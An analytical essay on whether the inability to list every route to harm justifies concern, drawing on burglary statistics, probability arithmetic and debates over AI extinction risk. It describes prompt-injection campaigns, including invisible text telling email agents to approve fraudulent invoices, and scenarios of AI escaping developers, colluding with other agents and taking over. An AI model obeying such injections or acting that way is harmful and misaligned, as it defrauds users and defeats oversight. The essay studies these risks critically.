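# When Being Unable to List Every Route to Harm Is a Valid Reason for Concern

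## The inference and the terms it uses

In debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), people often argue that harm is likely because an AI system could cause harm, or an attacker could make it cause harm, in more ways than anyone can list. GARP, a professional association of risk managers, takes a related position in rejecting the idea that organisations can bound AI risk by planning for the scenarios they have identified. Other people argue that a system is safe because nobody can describe a convincing way for it to do harm. Both groups infer how likely harm is from whether people can list the ways it could happen.

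The same reasoning applies to an ordinary house. A burglar can come in through a door, a window, a skylight or the garage. He can copy a key, pose as a meter reader, or cut through a wall at any of countless points. No householder could list every route. Yet the ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimates that England and Wales had 327,000 domestic burglaries in the year to December 2025, 22% fewer than the year before. That is about one burglary for every 75 homes, given roughly 25 million households. Burglars also use very few of the possible routes. In the year to March 2020 they came through a door in 76% of cases, according to ONS figures in the news article *Almost two thirds of burglaries happen while someone is at home*.

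Suppose a small firm hands its inbox to an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. The agent reads email and runs code. Anyone can write to the inbox, and some people will try prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent should treat only as data, in the hope that the model will obey them. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers. They also carried instructions for email-reading agents in white text one pixel high, so a person who opened the message saw only the invoice fraud.

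In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured how often such attacks work. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a real server with working email, chat, web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks through seven channels, with goals such as leaking private information or transferring money. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five language models ran the agent. The 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model. Against the most resistant model, 18 attacks (10.7%) succeeded, so at most three of the other 154, which included those sent by email, did. Newer models have since replaced the five, so these rates may be out of date.

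### Basic terms

A *route to harm* is a specific sequence of events or actions that ends in a given harm. In one route in the invoice case, the fraudster sends the email, the agent reads the invisible text, the model treats it as an instruction, and the agent approves the payment. *Unlisted routes* are all the routes that an analysis has not named.

The *attack surface* of a system is all the points and ways in which someone can attack it or make it fail, though definitions vary. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. *Attack surface definitions* samples several others, including one that covers little more than open network connections and running services. Under any of these definitions, an agent has a larger surface than a chatbot, which takes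 in only what its user types. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ties the size of the surface to what the agent can do. Removing an ability shrinks the surface, since an attacker can't make an agent send email if it has no means of sending any.

A set of routes is *unenumerable* if nobody could list it completely in practice, even if it is finite. Prompt injections are a finite example. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a modern model recognises about 100,000 of them. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that this allows about 10^250 different messages of 50 tokens, which is far too many to search. But not every possible message is a route to harm, and nearly all of these are gibberish. Even deliberate attacks mostly fail. In two public contests, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. The attacks that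 work also resemble one another, and Damianakis and Psounis sort them into six classes by how the text subverts the model. They hypothesise that these classes cover the space of attacks, and leave this for others to test. So people can describe patterns in a set even when it is far too large to list.

Three more terms concern what people do about routes they cannot list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines *red-teaming* as a systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Testers deliberately try to make the system fail or do harm. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The firm with the email agent might argue, for instance, that the agent can draft payments but only a member of staff can release them. The *residual risk*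 entry (IEC, 2013) in an international engineering vocabulary defines the term as the risk that remains after people have taken protective measures. For the firm, this would include the chance that a tired member of staff releases a fraudulent payment.

### Four claims about harm

Someone who points to an endless list of routes may be making any of four claims:

- Harm is possible.
- Nobody has ruled harm out.
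- Harm is likely.
- Harm deserves attention now.

Speakers slide from one to another without notice, partly because everyday phrases such as "it could happen" fit all four.

To say that harm is possible is to claim that at least one route really would end in harm if someone or something followed it. Such a claim can be false. If an air vent is ten centimetres wide, no adult burglar can climb through it, however easy the scene is to picture. Yet claims of possibility sound modest, and people seldom feel obliged to defend them. *The possibility bias is not justified* criticizes this habit among philosophers, who demand long arguments for claims of necessity but accept claims of possibility with almost no argument.

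The claim that nobody has ruled harm out is about what people know. Until someone measures the vent, nobody has ruled out entry through it, even if such entry is impossible. Hansson (2005), a philosopher who works on risk, treats this ignorance as part of what "risk" means, so there is a risk of explosion only when nobody knows whether an explosion will happen. Being unable to list every route bears most directly on the claim that nobody has ruled harm out, because one way to rule it out is to check every route, which nobody can do here.

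To say that harm is likely is to make a claim about probability, which is definite only if it specifies a subject and a period. According to the burglary figures, a given home in England and Wales will probably not be burgled this year, but it is practically certain that some home will be. Similarly, a person who calls harm from AI agents likely might mean harm from this agent this month, or from some agent somewhere this decade. Documenting a route to harm well does not establish how probable the harm is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about research on AI systems with badly specified goals, or in conditions unlike their training, which can establish that a particular kind of failure occurs but does not by itself establish a probability of extinction.

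To say that a harm deserves attention now is to make a claim about what to do. That claim depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how burdensome precautions would be and whether they can wait. People sensibly lock their doors even though any one home is unlikely to be burgled. Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) describes a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol and, for fun, puts it to his head. He should put it down even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. Other harms are likely but deserve almost no attention, such as an agent occasionally filing a newsletter in the wrong folder.

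Few logical links connect the four. If people know that harm is possible, they have not ruled it out, and if harm is likely, it is possible. Any other step needs a further premise, including the inference from an unfinished list to likely harm.

### The opposite error

The householder finds every door and window shut, cannot think of a way in and concludes that the house is secure. He infers that there is no route to harm, or at least that harm is unlikely, because nobody has named a convincing route. The strength of this inference depends on how well he looked and whether he would have noticed a way in. A manager who checked the inbox by eye, for example, would have missed the part of the invoice emails aimed at the agent, because the attackers had made it invisible to people.

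Expert knowledge does not remove the difficulty. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that experts have made mistakes before and that a rational decision-maker allows for the possibility of more. For a layperson, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. In *Fallacies of risk*, Hansson (2004) lists two errors related to the householder's, the "ostrich's fallacy" and the "proof-seeking fallacy", among ten mistakes common in public debates on risk.

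### What the number of routes implies about probability

A *disjunctive argument* is an argument that an outcome is likely because any one of many routes would bring it about. Whether more routes make the argument stronger depends on how probable the routes are and how independent they are of one another.

Take a thousand routes, each with a 0.1% chance of occurring in a given year. Suppose first that they are independent, so that news about one of them carries no information about the rest. Each route has a 99.9% chance of not occurring, and the chance that none of the thousand occurs is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one is therefore

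1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. Small chances have added up to something more likely than not.

Now suppose that the thousand routes are all ways to use one stolen master key, so they all work if the key is stolen and all fail if it isn't. The chance that at least one works is then the chance of the theft, 0.1%. That is lower than before by a factor of more than 600, even though the number of routes and the probability of each haven't changed.

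Between these extremes, the routes may fall into bundles. If the thousand routes formed six independent bundles, with the routes in each bundle either all open or all shut, the chance of at least one being open would be about 0.6%. The probability of harm is highest if the routes exclude one another, so that no two can occur in the same year. Their chances then add up to 100%, and harm is certain. A thousand routes at 0.1% each are thus compatible with any probability of harm from 0.1% to 100%.

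Correlation among routes can still leave the risk high. If routes share a cause, the risk depends on how probable that cause is, and a flaw that is already present opens all of them at once. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same flaw. Correlation among defences has the opposite effect from correlation among routes, because it makes the defences more likely to fail together. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together 0.1% of the time, but if whatever defeats one defeats the others, they will all fail together 10% of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to techniques for making AI systems safe, arguing that weaknesses shared by many techniques are more worrying than weaknesses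 peculiar to one, because they raise the risk of joint failure.

Even infinitely many routes to harm can leave the probability of harm low. Suppose the most probable route has a chance of 0.05%, and each later route has half the chance of the one before. These chances form a convergent series, meaning that their sum approaches a finite limit, in this case 0.1%. The chance of at least one event can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the probability of harm is at most 0.1%, whether or not the routes are independent. If the chances shrink more slowly, their sum can grow without limit. This happens when the chances are 0.05% divided by 1, by 2, by 3 and so on. With infinitely many such routes, all independent, harm is certain, but 10^250 of them would give a chance of only about 25%.

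The house seems to be the convergent kind. If doors still account for 76% of burglaries, windows, skylights, copied keys and holes in walls together account for about 0.3 percentage points of a home's yearly risk of about 1.3%.

The number of routes is also somewhat arbitrary. Entering through the back door is one route, or sixty if the analyst separately counts each minute of the hour in which the burglar might arrive. Dividing a route into finer variants can make the list as long as anyone likes without changing the probability of harm.

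### Accidents and opponents

All of this arithmetic treats the probability of a route as fixed, which is reasonable for accidents. If a homeowner nails down a loose roof tile, the storm risk from that tile goes away and the risk from the others stays the same. The assumption is less suitable for a burglar, because he chooses his route. If the back door is bolted, he may try the window instead, so the bolt removes less risk than the share of burglaries that used to come through the door. He also looks for the weakest point he can find, so the average strength of the house doesn't matter to him.

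Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, and malicious use, in which someone uses it to cause harm on purpose. For unlisted routes, it matters most whether anyone is searching for them. An *adaptive adversary* searches for a route that works and learns from failed attempts. Their chance of success depends on how many attempts they can make as well as on how rare the working routes are. Email agents already face such adversaries. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents. In one of the contests that Damianakis and Psounis examined, attackers could adapt as they went, and they favoured the kinds of attack that standard test collections underrepresent.

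An agent that deletes the wrong folder has had an accident, and a fraudster who tricks it into making a payment is an opponent. The case is harder to classify if the AI system itself searches for weaknesses to exploit. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, a study of public arguments about AI risk, attributes to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky the premise that security systems have human and machine holes that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit. On that premise, a training failure that looks like an accident to the developer would produce an opponent.

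## How the argument is made and disputed in debates about AI risk

Yudkowsky's premise about holes in security systems is part of a larger argument he makes with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit Yudkowsky co-founded. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they conclude that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task) with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds that it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is (getting an AI system to pursue goals its makers can live with), whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what would happen before anyone built one.

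### Gaps that a search will find

Security engineers ask how a clever opponent would break a system, as well as how it might break on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI developers to share this *security mindset*. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A powerful AI system searches through many more plans than its designers can examine.
2. The designers' safeguards work in the situations that the designers pictured.
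3. The plans that best achieve a goal are often extreme ones, which lead into situations nobody pictured.
4. Safeguards built with present knowledge have gaps in such situations.
5. Therefore a powerful system whose goal conflicts with its safeguards will find a gap and use it.

Soares compares this to a computer program with a dozen flaws, none of them serious in ordinary use. Users would hardly ever trigger all twelve by accident in the order that breaks the program, but an attacker can look for that order.

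Unlisted routes matter because an AI could search for them. If designers could list every situation, they could check their safeguards in each one, and the AI would gain nothing by searching. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference a search makes with a form of ice from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. The ice is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more of itself, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. People sometimes object that if such a crystal were possible, water molecules would have formed it by chance long ago. Nielsen replies that the crystal's absence so far makes an accident unlikely in the next thousand years, but is very little evidence about whether someone could design it, because even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules may never have come up by chance. Similarly,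 years without an accident are weak evidence about what an opponent could find.

The argument holds only if a gap exists and something is searching for it. A large number of unchecked situations doesn't guarantee a gap, just as a thousand unmeasured air vents may all be too narrow for a burglar.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, disputes that anything is searching for flaws while developers train a system. He argues that the laws that govern training are not adversaries. A defence that stops 99% of new computer attacks will soon stop almost none because attackers adapt to it, but he expects a training method that produces acceptable values 99% of the time to go on doing so, because the training algorithm doesn't adapt to defeat it. Pope grants that users attack AI systems after release, and that a bad enough training failure would create an adversary.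 He also points out that no human is perfectly robust, since torture or starvation could drive any decent person to act badly. He thinks the important thing is whether a person or an AI steers away from such situations.

Defenders of the security mindset accept that training algorithms aren't hostile. But they argue that training searches for a program that scores well, and that many combinations of goal and data would yield a hostile one. Developers therefore need the mindset when they choose what to train for, before any adversary exists. The dispute then depends on how often a training run that looks sound produces a system with dangerous aims, which can't be determined from the number of unlisted situations. If developers rely repeatedly on a method that works 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred independent training runs is about 63%.

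Yudkowsky considers it hopeless to try to outwit a hostile superintelligence. He proposes instead to test a design by asking whether the system would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its developers have already made a mistake, however well they have contained it. Designers can apply this standard without estimating any probabilities, but a forecast of disaster also requires the premise that developers will fall short of it.

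In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack that forecast. All three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited the strange behaviour of chatbots under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) as a clue to how a smarter AI would act in a new environment. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect that anyone will choose a superintelligence's inputs to make it misbehave. That is hard to accept as it stands, since fraudsters already write emails for AI agents to read.

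Their argument from experience is better. Developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing faults and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do it. But Barnett and colleagues point out that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Kraus also finds that the book doesn't make clear why the division between the two kinds of AI should be so sharp. If it isn't sharp, people would probably meet milder versions of some unlisted failures first, and could learn from them.

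### Predicting the winner without the moves

Suppose that a hostile superintelligence did exist. People naturally ask how it would win, and Yudkowsky and Soares answer with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Their argument appears in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

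1. Stockfish 17 is better than we are at steering a chessboard.
2. To predict its moves, we would have to be at least as good at chess as it is, so we can't predict them.
3. We can easily predict that it will beat us.
4. The same holds for AI that steers the real world. The smarter it is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will get where it is steering.

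Their conclusion that everyone dies also depends on the AI steering toward something that leaves no room for humans. They defend this elsewhere in the book, largely by comparing training with evolution, which favoured organisms that survive and reproduce but produced humans who crave ice cream.

The argument holds for chess, where a spectator can be nearly certain who will win without knowing what the next move will be. The rules fix the consequences of every move, but nobody can work them all out. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, the sensible conclusion is that the player has seen something the spectator hasn't.

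Variations on the chess match suggest that the argument doesn't depend on there being too many possible games to list. If Stockfish plays an identical copy of itself, there are as many possible games as before, but nobody can name the winner. If its programmers set it to lose as fast as it can, a beginner is in no danger of losing, though its moves are as hard to foresee as ever. If it starts without its queen, an amateur can usually beat it. All of these matches have too many possible games to list, but the prediction changes with the gap in ability, whether the players' goals conflict, and whether the stronger player can win from the starting position. A strong player will also reliably beat a beginner from a simple endgame in which someone could write out every line of play.

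Being unable to list every route to harm explains why a person who expects humanity to lose to a superintelligence can't say how, so a sceptic can't refute the prediction just by asking for the winning move. But it gives no reason to expect a loss in the first place. In chess, people expect to lose to computers because computers have a long record of beating them. No such record exists for a contest between a superintelligence and humanity, so anyone who predicts the result has to argue separately that the superintelligence would have the ability to win, that its goals would conflict with human goals, and that it would be in a position from which it could win.

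Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for them. The supplement's page for the chapter *We'd Lose* refers readers to the book for how AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer. Kraus reports that they expect a superintelligence to exploit science that humans haven't discovered, think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself within minutes. They compare the fight to one between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army.

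### Positions that no intelligence can win

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a superintelligent AI would start from an unwinnable position. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he assumes for the sake of argument that an AI is a hundred times smarter than humans at every kind of problem people solve. Even a poor chess player would beat it if it had only a king and pawns. He thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat it consistently at the computer strategy game StarCraft. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation without dying. Hoel says no strategy wins this game consistently, because the world is chaotic, information is limited and humanity starts with nearly all the resources. He asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's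 weather.

The claim about chess is easy to test. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes games between Stockfish and the essay's author, an amateur rated about 1100 on Elo, the usual scale of chess strength, where a typical grandmaster is rated about 2500. The author's nominal chance of winning an even game was one in a million, and the real chance was probably lower. The author won about 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about 50% when it started without both bishops, and 90% when it started without its queen. In the queen games, of which there were only ten, the author avoided blunders and exchanged pieces at every chance. Chess players count a queen as 9 points, so the author began those games with 39 points of material against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, increasing the advantage from 30% to 50%.

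The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that the chess program AlphaZero would fall from a rating of about 3500 to about 1500 without its queen. The amateur's results suggest an even steeper drop for Stockfish, because someone rated 1100 who wins nine games in ten is in effect facing a player rated well below 1100. But engines can get better at playing at a disadvantage. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* concerns an engine that people can play at fourteen handicaps, from two missing knights to a missing queen and both rooks. Its developers trained a related version to start without one knight, and that version plays evenly with grandmasters.

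So greater intelligence doesn't win from every position, and the size of the handicap it can overcome depends on the player. We can't learn from chess what position a real superintelligence would start from. One reader replied to Hoel that humanity may give AI control, as people let it make more and more of their decisions because it decides better than they do. The AI would then start with most of the power. Another reader pointed out that an AI needn't predict the weather if its plan works in any weather. The same reader noted that much depends on the word "consistently". An AI with a one-in-twenty chance of conquering the world couldn't do it consistently, but it would still be dangerous.

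In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that intelligence brings as much power as the argument requires. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His advantage comes from knowledge and institutions that other people built over centuries. By the same reasoning, an AI somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Intelligence also seems to be a modest advantage among people alive today. By the estimates Grace cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

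Grace anticipates the objection that humans are too alike in ability for comparisons between them to reveal much, and replies that the differences can be large. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2000 Elo points, which may be as big as the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. Her reply works for chess, but it doesn't show how much an ability far outside the human range would be worth. She also concedes that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which on her own account are the main sources of human power. Her argument about society applies best to a few AI systems that are slightly smarter than people, and she accepts that AI with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. She concludes that extinction from AI is a reasonable concern,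 but says she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

The Stockfish argument also leaves out that billions of people and their machines might respond in surprising ways, which are as hard to list as an attacker's moves. Kraus examines the book's story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer and destroys humanity, and finds a possible defence at almost every step. The developer could have taken warning signs seriously and guarded its files better, biology laboratories could have tightened their security, and cheap language models could have checked Sable's messages for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which would want to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people won't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents may collude with one another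 and exclude humans. Kraus replies that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent such collusion.

By the time of *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen had come to regard society's capacity to respond as the best sceptical argument. He observes that people usually allow an innovation, wait for problems and then deal with them, and that for every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol there are thousands of successes. But he worries that this takes time. Even Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. If AI brings discoveries as big as the bomb faster than institutions can adjust, the defenders' unlisted options may arrive too late. The value of those options therefore depends heavily on the speed of AI progress, which the chess analogy leaves out.

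### Many things that must go right

Soares has another argument, which covers the whole path to superintelligence and doesn't depend on a comparison with chess. Some people took him to believe that humanity would somehow manage to hit the narrow target of catastrophe. In 2022 he explained that he thinks the reverse: survival is the narrow target, and the chance of ruin within our lifetimes is above 90%. He called his explanation a toy model. In it, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with general abilities at or above the human level. As numbered premises, it looks like this:

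1. To survive AGI, humanity needs a workable strategy for using it safely, an organisation that adopts the strategy and has time to carry it out, and governments that don't get in the way.
2. Researchers must also notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.
3. The organisation that builds AGI must tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, recognise warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.
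4. Humanity is bad at things like these.
5. So something essential will probably go wrong, and humanity will be ruined.

If survival requires all of these things to go right, any one failure is enough for ruin. The argument is therefore disjunctive, although its author reaches it by listing requirements for success.

Soares anticipates the objection that the requirements are correlated, and he accepts it. A society that can meet one is more likely to meet the others, because all of them depend on its general competence. He therefore concedes that adding problems to the list can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. The estimate is also limited, he says, because humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for instance by learning to copy human brains into computers first.

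Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, and that otherwise it has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. The chance of survival is then about 12.8% with five requirements, about 10.1% with ten, and about 10% with a thousand. Adding requirements beyond the first few barely lowers the chance of survival, because it cannot fall below the 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet them all.

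The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the low opinion of humanity's competence. Soares supports that opinion with the American government's handling of COVID-19 and with how few AI researchers work on alignment. Other examples point the other way. Nielsen grew up expecting disaster from the ozone hole and from population growth, but an international treaty largely dealt with the first, and birth control, urbanisation and better food supplies relieved the second. He concludes that people easily confuse not knowing a solution with there being no solution. A few examples either way can't establish how humanity would handle AGI, but they do make confidence above 90% look hard to justify. The toy model also assumes that a misaligned AI would win, as one early reader complained, so every doubt about the Stockfish argument applies to it too.

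Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the opposite direction by listing ways to survive. They describe four:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
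- *Oversight:* AI with destructive goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. In this paper that includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, over a period of a few thousand years. The philosophers estimate the chance that each story comes true if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the chances of failure. Using conditional chances takes care of correlation, which simple multiplication would ignore. Their worked examples give very different results:

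| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also imagine someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.

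Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must now explain how humanity will survive. This conclusion seems premature. Soares can describe the future as a series of things that must all go right, and Cappelen and colleagues can describe it as a series of things that must all go wrong, but humanity's survival depends on the same facts either way. Anyone who offers a probability has to defend the numbers behind it. Cappelen and colleagues also can't be sure they have thought of every way to survive, and an unlisted one would lower the risk, just as an unlisted route to harm would raise it. They do consider some unusual possibilities, such as repeated good luck or a stalemate between rival AI systems, and fit several of them into the four stories.

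Unlisted failures matter most for judging oversight. Human supervisors, lie detectors for AI and shutdown switches all have some chance of failing, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. A 0.1% risk in each of a thousand independent years adds up to about 63%, as with the thousand independent routes earlier. Better safety tools might reduce the yearly risk faster than it accumulates. Cappelen and colleagues reply that danger will sometimes outpace safety, and that enough such periods would be fatal. Their argument depends heavily on the long horizon, and the case for doubting oversight over the next twenty years would be weaker.

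### Why a detailed route may be missing

An AI investor once complained, in Nielsen's hearing, that people who predict doom never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen understands the frustration, but he thinks the vagueness is worth preserving. He gives three reasons why a strong case is so hard to make, which he calls persuasion paradoxes:

1. The most direct way to argue for the risk of extinction is to describe a concrete route to it, but a convincing description would help someone to follow the route.
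2. A strong enough argument would lead people to act, and so would probably prevent what it predicts.
3. Any route that people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

He adds that these obstacles exist whether concern about superintelligence is well founded or "total baloney". If he is right, people should expect to find no detailed route to harm in public in both cases, so the absence of one is only weak evidence for either side.

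How far the paradoxes justify withholding detail depends on how much detail a sceptic wants. Publishing working instructions for a weapon would be reckless, but a person can explain a danger without them, and a sceptic can fairly ask for the level of detail Nielsen gave in 2025. He imagined a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for an engineered virus, then addressed the obvious doubts about whether safeguards would stop the AI from helping, whether such a virus could exist and whether anyone really wants to end the world.

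The paradox about persuasion applies to unconditional predictions of doom, but not to the title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That claim is conditional, so it could be true even if the book persuaded everyone not to build superhuman AI. The claim about superhuman intelligence is too strong. Some solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as Nielsen points out about mathematical proofs, so a person might be able to describe a route only after an AI had found it. People can also describe a plan that only a much faster or more capable mind could carry out.

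Yudkowsky and Soares offer one detailed route, a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. Kraus objects that the society in the story is implausibly careless. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developer does no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. The real world already has some, such as Europe's AI Act. But faults in one story don't rule out other routes to harm. Yudkowsky and Soares can always reply that a real superintelligence would do something cleverer, which irritates their critics.

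Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, another review, calls the book's case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett and colleagues go further and call it unfalsifiable. They complain that when chatbots behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the chatbots to seem friendly and that many hidden goals would produce the same behaviour. One could say the same about a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous, or he might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison is a little unfair, because people have long experience of colleagues and none of superintelligence. Still, if good behaviour by today's AI is no evidence against the theory, bad behaviour can't be strong evidence for it, yet the book's supplement cites several cases of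 bad behaviour as support.

A claim that nobody can test in advance may still be true, and Kraus warns that it is much too early for sceptics to conclude that they were right. It is harder to see what could justify great confidence in such a claim, as when Yudkowsky told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

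## What probability theory says about routes nobody has listed

Yudkowsky's 99.5% is a degree of belief, and people can use Bayes' rule to work out how evidence should change such a belief. The rule is simplest in odds. A 10% chance that a system is dangerous is the same as odds of 1 to 9. After a new observation,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. Here the two hypotheses are that a system is dangerous and that it is safe, and the observation is that nobody can list every way it might do harm.

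### When an unfinished list is evidence

For most complex systems, being unable to list every route to harm is about equally probable whether the system is dangerous or safe. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a hospital or a city's water supply, however well or badly people run it. If nobody could finish the list for 99% of dangerous systems and 97% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, and a person who started with a 10% chance of danger should move to about 10.2%. Anyone who wants to justify a much larger increase has to explain why the list could have been finished if the system were safe.

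A missing list is evidence of danger when safe designs are more likely than dangerous ones to come with a complete list. For example, if an email agent can only choose among five fixed replies, a careful designer could list everything it can do, and probably would. Suppose that 95% of safe designs of this kind come with a complete list, but only 20% of dangerous ones do. A missing list is then 16 times as probable if the design is dangerous (80% against 5%), so it raises a 10% chance of danger to 64%.

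An incomplete list also matters if somebody was confident because they thought it was complete. Suppose an engineer reports that there are exactly 40 ways into the firm's agent and that all of them are closed, and the firm cuts its estimate of danger from 10% to 1%. Then a colleague notices that the engineer forgot calendar invitations. The firm should raise its estimate again, perhaps most of the way back to 10%. It has only lost a reason for confidence, so it shouldn't go above 10% unless the omission suggests that the engineer was careless in other ways too. Closing the 40 routes still justifies an estimate below 10% if an attacker would probably have used one of them.

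The same test applies to people who infer safety because nobody has named a convincing route. A search of a safe system always comes up empty, because there is no working route to find. If the search would have found a route in 90% of dangerous systems, then finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and a 10% chance of danger falls to about 1.1%. If it would have found a route in only 5% of dangerous systems, the chance falls only to 9.5%. The householder who glances round his windows has made the weaker kind of search, while one who pays a locksmith to spend a week trying to get in may have made the stronger kind.

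### Estimating what nobody has seen

People can sometimes put a number on unlisted routes without listing any of them. The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds of event that nobody has yet observed. The usual way to estimate it dates from 1953 and bears the names of the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing:

1. Run n tests, drawn at random from the conditions in which people will use the system.
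2. Record what type of failure, if any, each test produced.
3. Count the types that appeared exactly once, and divide by n.

If 1,000 tests turn up 12 types of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next test will show a new type of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

The number of failure types seen exactly once can be used to estimate how often a new type will appear. The result of any one of the thousand tests would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if its type appeared exactly once, which is true of 12 tests. So after 999 tests, the next one reveals a new type of failure about 1.2% of the time, and one more test makes almost no difference to that rate. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many types of failure exist, which could be fifty or infinitely many.

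In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) use the same count to predict how often language models will make up facts that follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of birthdays. They expect that, before any corrective training, a model will invent at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once.

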